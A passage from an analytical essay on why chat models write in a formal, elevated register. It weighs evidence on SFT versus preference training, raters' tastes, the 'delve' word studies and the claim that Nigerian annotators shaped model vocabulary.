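| Dentella and colleagues | Students and Wikipedia contributors | Weak |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Students and members of the public | None |

The best evidence of overshooting is therefore that models used longer words, more nominalisations and more present participial clauses than researchers and BBC journalists did in their own genres. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) supports this. Its models paraphrased existing scientific texts, which kept the content closer to fixed, and the paraphrases had more complex syntax and more content words than the originals.

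Models use these features more than the target group does, as hypercorrection requires. But the features lack the single, well-known social meaning that a New Yorker's r had. Nobody in these studies asked readers whether nominalisations sound educated. The researchers in the sample are experts in computational linguistics, not necessarily in prose, so a skilled science writer might use even fewer nominalisations.

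The evidence is also older than the models most people use now. Most of it concerns GPT-4o, Llama 3 and other models from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Trhlik and colleagues studied, is among the newest. None of these studies compares the register of the leading models of late 2026 with human writing, so they can't show whether chat models have become more casual since. ChatGPT's system prompt shows how easily a developer could make a model more casual without retraining it.

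### Is SFT or preference training responsible?

Comparing base models with chat models shows that later training changes the register, but not which stage causes the change. Meta, for instance, uses both SFT and DPO to make the chat versions of Llama. Separating their effects requires a copy of the model from after each stage, which only some developers of open models release.

*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) has the most direct evidence. It measures how much of a user's informality a model reproduces in its answer, on a scale where 0 means none. OLMo-2-7B, an open model, scored 0.039 after SFT and 0.009 after DPO. The base model scored 0.413 when the question was in the chat format used by the later versions, but only 0.023 when it was part of a transcript. SFT therefore removes nearly all the informality if the base model is tested in the chat format, but slightly increases it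 if the base model is tested with a transcript. The paper tested six model lineages, using three formats for the base model, and only three lineages reproduced less informality after SFT than the base model did in every format.

The step from SFT to DPO is easier to interpret because the format stays the same. The score fell at this step in all ten lineages, which is good evidence that preference training makes models less likely to answer informal users informally. In OLMo-2-7B, though, little informality remained after SFT.

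A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean more elevated language, since a model that ignores a user's slang may answer in plain, neutral English. In nine of the ten lineages, preference training made models use British spelling less with users who use it. British spelling isn't low-status, so this looks like a move towards one standard variety rather than towards more prestigious language.

Other studies have followed models through the same stages but measured how similar or predictable their answers are. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", to answer with a single word. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

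Parikh then gave the prompts to open models from each training stage. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the most common answer 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after SFT and 58% after DPO, and was 57% after a final round of reinforcement learning. SFT also produced the largest change in the smaller OLMo 3 7B and in Tülu 3 8B, where DPO and reinforcement learning made the common answers slightly less frequent.

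Part of the jump at SFT comes from learning to answer at all, since a base model may respond to "Name a tree" with more prompts of the same kind. Parikh therefore also looked at the probabilities the models gave to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56–68% of categories, against 17% by chance, and SFT didn't raise that share. It mostly made the models more likely to give the answers they already favoured.

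One-word answers have no tone or sentence structure, so the census can't measure formality. "Serendipity" does offer some evidence about showy vocabulary, because it ranks 113th by frequency in ordinary text among the 122 different words the models gave. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never chose it in 199 attempts. The SFT version chose it 14% of the time, the DPO version 7% and the final version 2%. In this one case, SFT introduced a fancy word and preference training made it rarer. This is weak evidence, because the smaller models never chose the word at any stage.

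How much a model's answers vary also depends on the data used at each stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much answers differed in meaning, using 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 kinds of task. In the Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity and DPO another 4%. In the Instruct version, which answers directly, SFT removed 38% and DPO another 23%. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base, without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of its diversity.

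The Think version was trained on answers from only two other models, while the Instruct version had a wider range of sources, which may be why it had more diversity left for DPO to remove. It is therefore risky to generalize about which stage reduces diversity. Diversity of meaning also differs from variety of wording. The Think version's stories became much more varied in wording even as they grew more alike in meaning.

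*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) measured the predictability of very short stories written by two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at every stage of training. A base model from the other family assigned a probability to every token in each story. The less probable the tokens were, the higher the story's surprise score. The researchers also calculated a familiarity gap, which is a story's surprise score under the fully trained model from the writer's own family minus its score under that family's base model. A negative gap means that training has made this kind of story more predictable for that family.

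| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2: surprise to outside model | OLMo-2: familiarity gap | Zephyr: surprise to outside model | Zephyr: familiarity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.915 | +0.434 | 2.105 | +0.243 |
| SFT | 9.2% lower than base | −0.121 | 24.9% lower than base | −0.139 |
| DPO | 7.0% lower than base | −0.567 | 24.0% lower than base | −0.325 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.7% lower than base | −0.581 | none | none |

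The stories became more predictable to an outside model at SFT and stayed about as predictable afterwards, but they kept becoming more familiar to the family's own trained model at DPO. Models predict their own text easily, which distorts the figures for the first and last stages. However, neither of the two models used to calculate OLMo-2's familiarity gap generated the SFT or DPO stories, so the large change between those stages is fairly reliable. The results suggest that SFT teaches a general assistant style, while preference training adds habits more specific to one family.

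These habits could be formal or informal. A model that began every story with "So, get this" would be very predictable, while one that adopted rare, elevated words could become less predictable to an outsider. The measurements of conformity and predictability show that SFT can change a model's writing a great deal before any preference training, but they don't show that it makes the writing formal.

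It is hard to predict how later training will change a particular habit that a model learns during SFT. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits that Tülu 3 models had learned at that stage. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others with no clear pattern, but the habits generally did not disappear.

Open models may also be a poor guide to commercial ones. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a Mandarin construction similar to "not X, but Y". Human writers used it 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, and commercial models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times. Ten of twelve open models, from the base, SFT and DPO stages, used it less than 0.5 times. The open models' training evidently lacked whatever made the commercial models use the construction so often, and it could also lack whatever would lead commercial models to use elevated English.

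### Raters' tastes can enter through SFT

An effect that appears at SFT can still originate with raters, because older chat models trained on raters' preferences write many of the answers used in SFT. Karouzos and colleagues report that the SFT answers for Olmo 3 Instruct came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, among other sources. If OpenAI's raters favoured dense, impersonal prose and Olmo 3 learned it from these answers, anyone measuring the model stage by stage would attribute that style to SFT.

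DPO doesn't isolate human taste either, because a GPT model chose the better answer in some of Olmo 3 Instruct's preference pairs. A clearer test would train two copies of one base model on the same questions, one with answers written by people and the other with answers from a chat model. It would then compare the copies' nominalisations, pronouns and rare words before any preference training. If only the copy trained on the chat model's answers wrote denser prose than the people did, the style would have come from the chat model, and perhaps from its raters. If both copies did, imitating answers would be enough to produce the style, whatever raters prefer.

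## Do raters prefer texts with prestige words when the content is the same?

Raters can only be responsible for a model's vocabulary if they prefer it, whether they influence the model directly or through answers it copied from another model. Tom Juzek, a computational linguist, and Zina Ward, a philosopher of science, both at Florida State University, tested this twice by asking people to choose between two texts on the same subject, one with more of the words that chat models overuse. The first test was inconclusive. The second found a small preference for those words, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published statistics suggest.

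### Finding the words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, started with 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical research. They found about 7,300 words that were significantly more common in 2024 than in 2020. Some, such as "omicron", had become more common for an obvious reason. The researchers went through the words starting with the steepest increases, and set aside those they could explain, until they had 50 that they couldn't.

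A sudden rise doesn't prove that chat models are behind it. "Mash", for instance, had become ten times as common, though nobody thinks of it as a ChatGPT word. So Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries. They kept only those of the 50 words that ChatGPT used significantly more often than the human authors had. That left 21, which they call focal words. These are the rates for four of them, per million words:

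| Word | PubMed, 2020 | PubMed, 2024 | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.2 | 14.4 | 183 | 23 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 44.2 | 163 | 316 |
| underscores | 4.5 | 45.2 | 60 | 1,049 |
| surpasses | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4 | 4 |

Most of the focal words were far rarer in news text and on Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the pretraining text is an unlikely source of their overuse. Juzek and Ward then measured how predictable the human and ChatGPT abstracts were for Meta's Llama 2, where a lower score means more predictable. The base version gave them nearly the same score, 1.616 for the human abstracts and 1.633 for ChatGPT's. The chat version scored them 1.051 and 0.886, so ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable. The two versions share an architecture, which suggests that the later training caused the change. But that training included SFT as well as preference training,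 and ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in much more than the 21 focal words. In the chat version of Llama 3, the scores were almost equal, at 1.174 and 1.165.

### The first rating test

For the rating test, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote two abstracts of about 100 words for each paper. One had to contain at least three of the 21 focal words, and the other had to avoid all of them, along with 21 other suspected focal words. Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India through an online platform and asked each to choose between the abstracts in 15 pairs. Five pairs were real comparisons, and ten were decoys in which neither abstract had focal words. Many participants failed the attention checks or went too fast, so only 607 ratings of the real comparisons were usable.

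Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without focal words, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). If people had no preference, a result at least this far from an even split would occur about 17% of the time, and researchers usually want that probability below 5%.

ChatGPT had put "delve" in the first sentence of well over half of the word-rich abstracts, so Juzek and Ward limited such abstracts to 15 of the 30 real pairs and analysed those pairs separately. In them, raters chose the version without focal words about 58% of the time (p = 0.023). In the other 15 pairs, they chose the version with focal words about 52% of the time (p = 0.651). That result implies a standard error of nearly four percentage points, so the true share choosing the version with focal words could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 59%. Raters could therefore have a real preference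 of several points in either direction.

The paired abstracts also differed in content. In one pair, about blood pressure after a spinal cord injury, the abstract with more prestige words ends by saying that the findings "surpass previous knowledge", a claim the other abstract doesn't make. ChatGPT seems to have added the claim because it had to use "surpass" somewhere, and Juzek and Ward concede that forcing words into an abstract can make it worse. The other abstract isn't in plain English either, since it says the findings "highlight the crucial role" of managing blood pressure.

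Later papers have sometimes overstated what Juzek and Ward found. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that they concluded preference training is the most likely origin of words like "delve" in model output. Boggia (2026) describes their result more accurately in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, an essay on a different habit of chat models, saying that the model comparison was consistent with that origin but left the question open.

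### The larger test

Juzek and Ward published a follow-up in 2025 to improve on the experiment's materials. This time they chose the words by comparing two versions of one model, Llama 3.2 3B. The base version and the Instruct version (Meta's name for the chat version) each wrote continuations of 9,853 PubMed abstracts. They scored each word by the percentage increase in its frequency from Base to Instruct. "Nuanced" rose by about 8,300%, so the Instruct version used it about 84 times as often. Of the 32 words that other researchers had already named as typical of AI writing, 28 were more common in the Instruct version.

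Juzek and Ward then made matched pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with many high-scoring words and one with few. They showed the pairs to 400 people in the Global South, where developers often hire raters. Of the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, 52.4% favoured the version with more high-scoring words.

Even at face value, that is a small margin, equal to a Bradley–Terry reward gap of about 0.1. Ward called it "a very slight preference" in the Science Friday radio interview *‘Delving’ Into The ‘Realm’ Of AI Word Choice* (2025). If the preference exists, optimisation might still turn it into a strong habit.

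### Is 52.4% different from chance?

Juzek and Ward reported two tests, and neither is decisive despite its low p-value. A chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with an even split, gave a value of 9.4 and a p-value below 0.01. A mixed-effects model gave an average preference of 0.524, with a *z* of 33.2 and a p-value below 0.001.

The chi-square test treats every rating as an independent coin toss. For 4,039 tosses of a fair coin, the standard error of the share of heads is

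$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{4039}} \approx 0.0079$$

The observed share is 0.024 above one half, or about 3 standard errors. Squaring that gives about 9, consistent with the reported value. But the ratings came from at most 400 people, so each person gave ten or so on average. Someone who likes ornate words will choose them repeatedly, so ten ratings from that person are weaker evidence about people in general than ten ratings from ten people. The coin-toss calculation doesn't account for this.

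The mixed-effects model does allow for it, by letting people and pairs of abstracts vary around the average. The trouble lies in what the *z* measures. Statistical software normally reports *z* as the estimate divided by its standard error, which is its distance from zero. A large value therefore rules out the possibility that nobody ever picks the word-rich version. Nobody had suggested that. If people have no preference, the average should be 0.5, and the published figures are enough to redo the test against that value:

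$$\text{standard error} = \frac{0.524}{33.2} \approx 0.0158$$

$$z = \frac{0.524 - 0.5}{0.0158} \approx 1.5, \qquad p \approx 0.13$$

If people had no preference, a result this lopsided would turn up in about one experiment in eight. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 49.3% to 55.5%, so the data are consistent both with no preference and with a preference about twice as large as the one reported.

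The variance between participants in the same model supports this reading. Juzek and Ward report it as 0.104, which over 400 people is enough by itself to produce a standard error of √(0.104/400), or 0.016, the same as the one implied by the *z*. It also corresponds to a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points between individuals. If that is right, some participants chose the word-rich version most of the time and others seldom did, so the average of 52.4% describes few of them well.

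The experiment was too small to reliably detect an effect of this size, so these results don't show that the preference is absent. A study with the same design would need about 1,350 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 52.4%. An easier first step would be to refit the model to the individual ratings and test whether the average differs from 50%. The first study did use a sensible baseline, because it compared the focal words with the decoys, which came out at exactly 50%.

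### Were these prestige words?

If a larger study confirmed the preference, it would help to explain why chat models overuse certain words. It wouldn't show that raters reward prestige, because Juzek and Ward chose the words for being overused. One of them is "radar", which isn't a prestige word but rose by 2,590%. Several of the abstracts were about radar, and the Instruct version picked up the word while the base version did not.

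A percentage rise also gives high scores to words that started out very rare. Each version of Llama wrote about two million tokens, so a word that the base version used once would need only 84 uses in the Instruct version to match the rise of "nuanced". *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) ranks words by a similar ratio and reports that many of the most overused words are extremely rare in the matching human text.

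The alternative is to subtract. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, gave the first halves of 42,000 PubMed abstracts to base and chat versions of six model families, and used the second halves as the human comparison. For each word they calculated the share of 50-word stretches in which it appeared, in the human text (*H*), the base version's (*B*) and the chat version's (*C*). Their score for the shift after the base stage is

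$$\min(C - H,\; C - B) - \max(0,\; B - H)$$

If a word appears in 10% of the stretches of text written by people, 12% of those by the base version and 20% of those by the chat version, the chat version is 10 points above people and 8 above the base version. The formula takes the smaller gap, 8, and subtracts the 2 points by which the base version exceeds people, which gives 6.

"To", "these" and "this" show the largest shifts on this measure. "Furthermore" (7.5 points) and "additionally" (6.5) are close behind, along with "research" and "study". The researchers conclude that chat models exaggerate wording that was already typical of scientific writing. Some of these words are formal, but hardly any are showy. "Highlight" and "crucial" are both in the top twenty, so the supposedly neutral abstract about blood pressure in the first rating test was itself full of chat-model vocabulary. The score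 is called the Triangulated Preference Shift, but it can't separate the effects of preference training from those of SFT either.

Juzek and Ward (2025) sensibly removed the best-known AI words from their pairs, since participants might have recognised them. The result therefore doesn't cover the words people complain about most. They also picked the pairs with the most extreme contrast in word scores. Two ordinary answers to a user's question will rarely differ that much, so in real training data the same preference would probably change fewer choices.

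To test whether raters prefer prestigious words, a researcher would have to measure prestige separately from models' word use. Labov's test with the imaginary personnel managers could be adapted to writing. One group of people would read sentences that differ in a single word, such as "the result shows" and "the result underscores", and mark the best job that each writer could hold. Words that led readers to choose a better job would count as prestigious. A second group would then choose between answers containing those words and answers containing plainer ones. Chat models should overuse half of the prestigious words but not the other half. If raters favoured both halves, that would suggest a preference for prestige. If they favoured only the overused half, something other than prestige must make those words appealing.

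Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, use the triangulated score to examine whether preference learning moves models towards a "language of prestige". Because this score compares texts, it can show a shift in what models write but not whether raters preferred it.

### Do whole texts give a clearer answer?

Other rating studies from 2026 compare complete texts and find larger preferences, but the texts they compare differ in much more than a few words. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, raters tended to prefer a model's paraphrase of a scientific text to the human original, mainly because they found it clearer and more exciting, though they preferred the original in a substantial share of cases. The models were often instructed to make the text clearer, so the preference for clarity may simply mean that they succeeded.

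Participants in *LLM or Human?* (2026) chose between three kinds of research abstract. They chose human abstracts edited by a model 45% of the time, and human abstracts and wholly model-written ones 27–28% of the time each. The wholly model-written abstracts didn't beat the human ones, which suggests that chat-model vocabulary wasn't the attraction. Participants who praised the edited versions said these combined human substance with a model's clarity. The preference came mostly from participants who had been told who wrote each abstract, 55% of whom chose the edited version, so knowing the authorship also played a part.

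These results make it plausible that raters like some of the changes models make to prose. But they don't repeat the matched-pair test of vocabulary, and the larger study by Juzek and colleagues contains no ratings.

### When readers notice a word

In the 2025 experiment's most suggestive result, participants chose the word-rich abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. The overall figure of 52.4% implies that about a quarter of all ratings involved "nuanced". That share is high for one word, probably because of how the pairs were selected. "Nuanced" has a score in the thousands, so a single occurrence would be enough to make the contrast within a pair look extreme.

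Without those pairs, the evidence for a preference is stronger. Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between participants, so dropping a quarter of the ratings would raise the standard error only slightly, to perhaps 0.018. That would put 54.5% about 2.5 standard errors above chance, which would normally count as significant. But Juzek and Ward hadn't planned to look at any particular word and noticed the pattern afterwards, and anyone who checks enough words will find one that splits the data this clearly by chance.

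They tentatively suggest that "nuanced" stuck out, as "delve" had in the first study. Participants recruited online probably know the jokes about how ChatGPT writes. If so, a word can lose its value, or even count against a text, once readers connect it with a machine. Another possibility is that people dislike "nuanced" because it adds nothing to most biomedical abstracts. Labov's listeners reacted to the corrected vowel in much the same way, long before chatbots were common.

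Models' vocabulary has changed too. In the table of focal words, GPT-4o mini used "delves" about an eighth as often as ChatGPT-3.5, but "underscores" 17 times as often. Juzek and Ward mention several possible reasons, including deliberate intervention by OpenAI, raters who had begun to react to overused words, and an artefact of their method, since both models worked from summaries by ChatGPT-3.5. If raters did punish "delves", they evidently weren't yet punishing "underscores". In the Science Friday interview, Juzek said that people discuss "underscore", "multifaceted" and "necessitate" less, and that these words may spread more easily as a result.

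Peer review offers a much larger body of evidence on whether readers stop rewarding elaborate words. In *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, Zheng (2026) analysed 124,615 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, between 2018 and 2025. Zheng measured elaborate language by counting the syllables in all words of three or more syllables in the abstract, then dividing by the abstract's total word count, with technical terms counted separately. This is an indirect measure of prestige, but it has the advantage of not being derived from a chat model's output.

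In 2018, an abstract one standard deviation more elaborate than average was associated with a human review score 0.142 standard deviations higher. By 2025 the figure was −0.015, close to zero. The papers had also changed over those years, so Zheng needed reviews made to a constant standard. Another team had reviewed submissions from every year with one model family and one prompt, all within a few months of 2025. In those machine reviews, the bonus for elaborate words was 0.080 for the 2018 papers and 0.082 for the 2025 papers. Forty random word lists, run through the same analysis, showed no comparable drift between human and machine reviewers. Over the same period, the abstracts became about a third more elaborate by this measure.

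Zheng thinks elaborate prose used to signal effort, and reviewers discounted it once anyone could produce it with a prompt. The timing fits only roughly. The human figure fell to 0.018 in 2020, recovered to 0.080 in 2022, and was near zero again for the 2023 conference, whose papers were submitted before ChatGPT came out. Zheng acknowledges that an ordinary change of taste would look the same in the data. The bonus for technical terms also disappeared, so reviewers didn't turn against empty elaboration alone. Better papers may also have had more elaborate abstracts in 2018, so the early bonus doesn't prove that reviewers ever rewarded the words themselves.

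Readers can also tire of wording that would be harmless if they met it once. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found "rather than" about seven times as often in natural language processing papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses without knowing which papers they came from. Almost none of the 2019 uses annoyed them, but about one in ten of the 2026 uses did. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, but for each of them, about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one.

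Yet answers containing "rather than" tended to win in the preference datasets that Zamaraeva and colleagues examined, some of which used human raters and others AI judges. The phrase isn't especially prestigious, but their explanation would apply equally to words that are. They conjecture that comparing two answers rewards a contrast that sounds careful but can't capture the harm of repeating it throughout a text. Similarly, a rater who sees "nuanced" once may take it for precision, even though users who see it in every second answer learn to skip it.

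## Do raters reward a register they do not use themselves?

Raters differ in the tone they prefer. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven collections of preference data and found that people on Reddit and Chatbot Arena tended to choose informal answers, while raters in the PRISM and HH-RLHF datasets tended to reject them. Whether raters reward a more formal register than their own therefore depends on the raters and the task.

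### How tastes in tone differ between groups

Movva and colleagues find features in the data, whereas earlier research usually started from a feature that someone already suspected, such as length or politeness. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and the researchers subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild each difference from about four of 32 available ingredients, so each ingredient comes to represent a recurring way in which two answers differ, such as emojis in one and none in the other. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which an ingredient is strong and writes a short description of it. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the description if the results don't match the ingredient.

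The last step is a regression that estimates how much a feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant. These are the results that bear on tone, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Who chose, and between what | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Forum users voting on other people's comments | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers comparing a model's answers | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
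| PRISM | Recruited participants comparing answers from 21 models | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 |
| PRISM | The same participants | Neutral, informational tone without personal opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Raters comparing four answers by one model | Impersonal, analytical descriptions | −9 |

A change of 9 points means that an answer wins about 54.5% of the time when only it has the feature and about 45.5% when only its rival does. In Bradley–Terry terms, that is a reward gap of 0.18, compared with about 0.14 for slang on Reddit. The lead in PRISM is nearly twice the one Juzek and Ward found for overused words, but Movva and colleagues compared each PRISM participant's favourite of four answers with the least favourite, which makes any preference look larger.

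The features' improvement over chance in predicting raters' choices was about two-thirds that of a full reward model. Some Community Alignment raters had explained their choices in writing, and in 60% of cases at least one feature active in the pair matched the explanation, compared with 33% for features picked at random. These are correlations, so raters who chose a formal answer may have done so because it was better informed.

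A separate test showed the clearest contrast between the groups. GPT-5-mini judged which answer in each of 10,000 pairs per dataset had more of "an informal, expressive tone (jokes, exclamations, emojis)". Chatbot Arena users strongly preferred the more informal answer, whereas in PRISM the dislike of informality was the largest effect of any feature tested. But the description of informality combines several things, and a person who finds an emoji out of place in an answer about abortion may not object to "don't". The features in the table don't isolate rare or elevated words either. The one from HH-RLHF contrasts neutral language with swearing, and the first one from PRISM combines formality with political balance. The results are therefore better evidence about manners than about vocabulary.

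### Why the groups might differ

The groups had different reasons for choosing. Chatbot Arena users ask their own question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote without pay. Reddit users vote on comments written by people, often in a conversation they joined for fun, and a good joke may serve onlookers better than the person who asked. Crowd workers judge answers for pay, and may pick the one that looks most like proper work. These different purposes fit the pattern, but the groups also differ in their questions, answers and demographics, and nobody has varied the purpose alone.

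The subject matter may also explain why raters preferred a formal tone. PRISM's organisers encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where a flippant answer can easily offend. Movva and colleagues found that participants disliked both answers that declined to take a position and answers that gave definite opinions, so they probably wanted balance, and the balanced answers may also have been the formal ones. *HumT DumT* (2025), which measures how human-like an answer's tone is, gives this explanation some support. The answers people preferred were about 4% less human-like overall, with signs of a stronger preference on value-laden questions. However, the preferred answers were less human-like within every topic examined, including technology and coding, so contentious subjects can account for only part of the preference for a more distant tone.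 Greetings were an exception, since people liked a friendlier "Hi!".

Community Alignment's raters and PRISM's received the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values, but the two datasets contain different kinds of preference because their answers varied in different ways. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, which varied in tone and in willingness to answer at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all four answers to reflect diverse values, so the content varied and the style hardly did. Raters can only express a preference about something that differs between the answers they compare. If every answer in a dataset is formal, the dataset will contain no evidence of a taste for formality, even if all the raters have one.

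Averages also hide disagreement within each group. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), an answer with a table beat an otherwise identical one 54% of the time for a user with average tastes, but an estimated 42% of users preferred the answer without the table, and 46% disliked emojis. Overall, raters in Community Alignment strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them leaned toward paragraphs. The strength of this preference varied with age, gender and education. Education is the closest measure in these data to Labov's class scale, and none of the features whose appeal varied with education concerned formality. This is only weak evidence that raters with more and less schooling agree about formality, because the answers in this dataset differed little in style.

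Labov's finding about attention to speech suggests another interpretation, which Movva and colleagues do not propose. New Yorkers used more prestigious pronunciations when reading out a word list, which drew attention to their speech, than when chatting. If attention affects judgement in the same way, a person might prefer the formal answer when doing crowd work that an employer may check, but the casual one when voting on Reddit.

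The analogy has weaknesses. Labov recorded the same people in each style, whereas these datasets come from different people. Chatbot Arena users also compare two answers side by side, which ought to draw their attention to wording, and they still favour informality. One way to test the idea would be to repeat the analysis on *compar:IA*, a French government website where the public can compare models. Its unpaid visitors had cast more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, mostly on answers in French (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). If they favoured informal answers too, that would support the explanation from purpose. However, schools and universities use the site a good deal, so some of those votes come from people in classrooms.

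### Is "delve" ordinary English for the raters?

The formal language that raters reward differs from their own only if they write less formally themselves, and some may not. In April 2024 the *Guardian* journalist Alex Hern proposed that ChatGPT's use of "delve" came from African workers who helped to train it, because the word was much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. If he is right, these workers were passing on vocabulary they already used, and linguistic insecurity is not needed to explain their preference.

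Three researchers or teams have looked for the word in corpora (large collections of text). Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for most national varieties, and found no variety in which the words ChatGPT overuses were especially common. But a word that appears once or twice per million words would turn up only once or twice in a sample that small, so a real threefold difference between countries could easily go unnoticed.

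Ugwuanyi (2026) used a much larger corpus of online news in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*. "Delve into" occurred about 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words from 2018 to 2022 and 4.7 times in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Malaysia, Hong Kong and India had some of the highest rates, and Nigeria and Ghana were not at the top. Ugwuanyi concludes that the evidence does not support Hern's claim, and objects to Hern's calling it "the final indignity" that African English should now sound like a machine. The figures do show that "delve" isn't distinctively Nigerian. But Hern compared Nigeria with England and the United States, and Nigeria's rate could be well below Malaysia's and still be above both of theirs. News prose is also only a rough guide to how people write business emails.

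The third check supports Hern, but on very thin evidence. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found forms of "delve" 5 times in about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and 22 times in 7 million words of American English. The rates are 12.5 and 3.1 per million, a fourfold difference. With five occurrences, the Nigerian rate could plausibly be between 4 and 29 per million. That range would be too narrow if two or three of the five came from one writer. The two collections also contain different kinds of text.

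Even a solid result on "delve" would not establish that raters reward the words they use. The participants in Juzek and Ward's first rating test came from India, where "delve into" is relatively common in the news, yet they tended to choose against abstracts that opened with "delve".

### Did Nigerian raters leave a trace in Llama?

Chooi also looked for the influence of Nigerian raters on whole models. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. In March 2024, the data company Scale AI shut Nigerian workers out of Remotasks, its platform for such work. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Chooi infers that Nigerians probably helped train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1. Meta has not confirmed this.

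If Nigerian raters passed on their English to the models, Llama 2's chat version should have moved towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1's should not have. Chooi counted every pair of adjacent words in the models' answers and measured how far the pairs' frequencies were from those in the Nigerian and American collections, on a scale from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no word pairs in common).

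| Model | Distance from Nigerian English: base | chat | Distance from American English: base | chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.6913 | 0.6946 | 0.7062 | 0.7128 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.6915 | 0.7091 | 0.7064 | 0.7224 |

Chooi reports that Llama 2 moved towards Nigerian English after training and Llama 3.1 moved away from it, but this is true only relative to American English. Both chat models ended up further from both varieties than their base versions were. Llama 2 moved away from Nigerian English by 0.0033 and from American English by 0.0066, and its reported move towards Nigerian English is only the difference between those two small numbers. The base models, trained mostly on web text before any rater was involved, were already closer to the Nigerian collection than to the American one. The measure must therefore reflect something other than nationality, most likely the kinds of text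 in each collection, which Chooi acknowledges could explain the result.

Contractions give a hint that is easier to interpret. "It is" and "is not" were among the word pairs that best distinguished the Nigerian texts and Llama 2's chat answers, while "it's a" and "it's not" were typical of the American texts and Llama 3.1's answers. Chooi links this to research describing formal English in Nigeria as a sign of learning, which most people acquire at school and not at home. A general drift towards formality in training should have affected both models. However, Meta changed much else between the two, including the examples used for SFT, and a survey that Chooi cites found that 87% of students at one Nigerian university used contractions in writing. The chat version of Llama 3.1 also used "delve" more often than that of Llama 2, 12 times against 7 in texts of similar length. If Nigerian raters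 were the source of the word, Llama 2 should have used it more, but these counts are also too small to support a conclusion.

### Writing as one was taught to

Frequency counts don't capture everything African writers have said about their own English. The American investor Paul Graham wrote in April 2024 that "delve" was a sign of ChatGPT, and many Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school. In one reply that Ugwuanyi quotes, the writer pointed out that people who learn English largely from books use many "written-first" words.

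In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, the Kenyan writer Marcus Olang (2025) describes a forty-minute composition that pupils wrote at the end of primary school, which could decide which secondary school they went to. Pupils filled exercise books with "wow words" and learned to open with a proverb. A character who "strode purposefully" earned more marks than one who walked. Olang traces this style to the English of colonial administrators and headmasters, and says that after independence it became a marker of class, needed for university and for office jobs.

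By this account, elevated English is fully a prestige register, and the people who reward it also write it. A rater with this education who picks "liberates" over "gives off" may be applying the standard their teachers used to mark their work. The rater's own usage would then match the level they reward. Such a rater might also be linguistically secure, with no mismatches on Labov's index.

Olang attributes ChatGPT's style to its training text rather than to Kenyan raters. He thinks models came to sound like Kenyan examination candidates because both learned from the same kind of formal text, which for the models meant books, academic papers and legal documents. If so, the likeness could have arisen without any influence from raters. This explanation fits less well with the finding that base models write much more like people than chat models do, since base models were trained on the same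 books.

His example also shows why raters' own usage has to be measured in writing with a comparable purpose. Compositions for an examiner are among the most careful writing people do, and the same person may use no wow words in messages to friends. Researchers would need a sample of that person explaining something to a stranger to see which habit carries over to a chat model's task.

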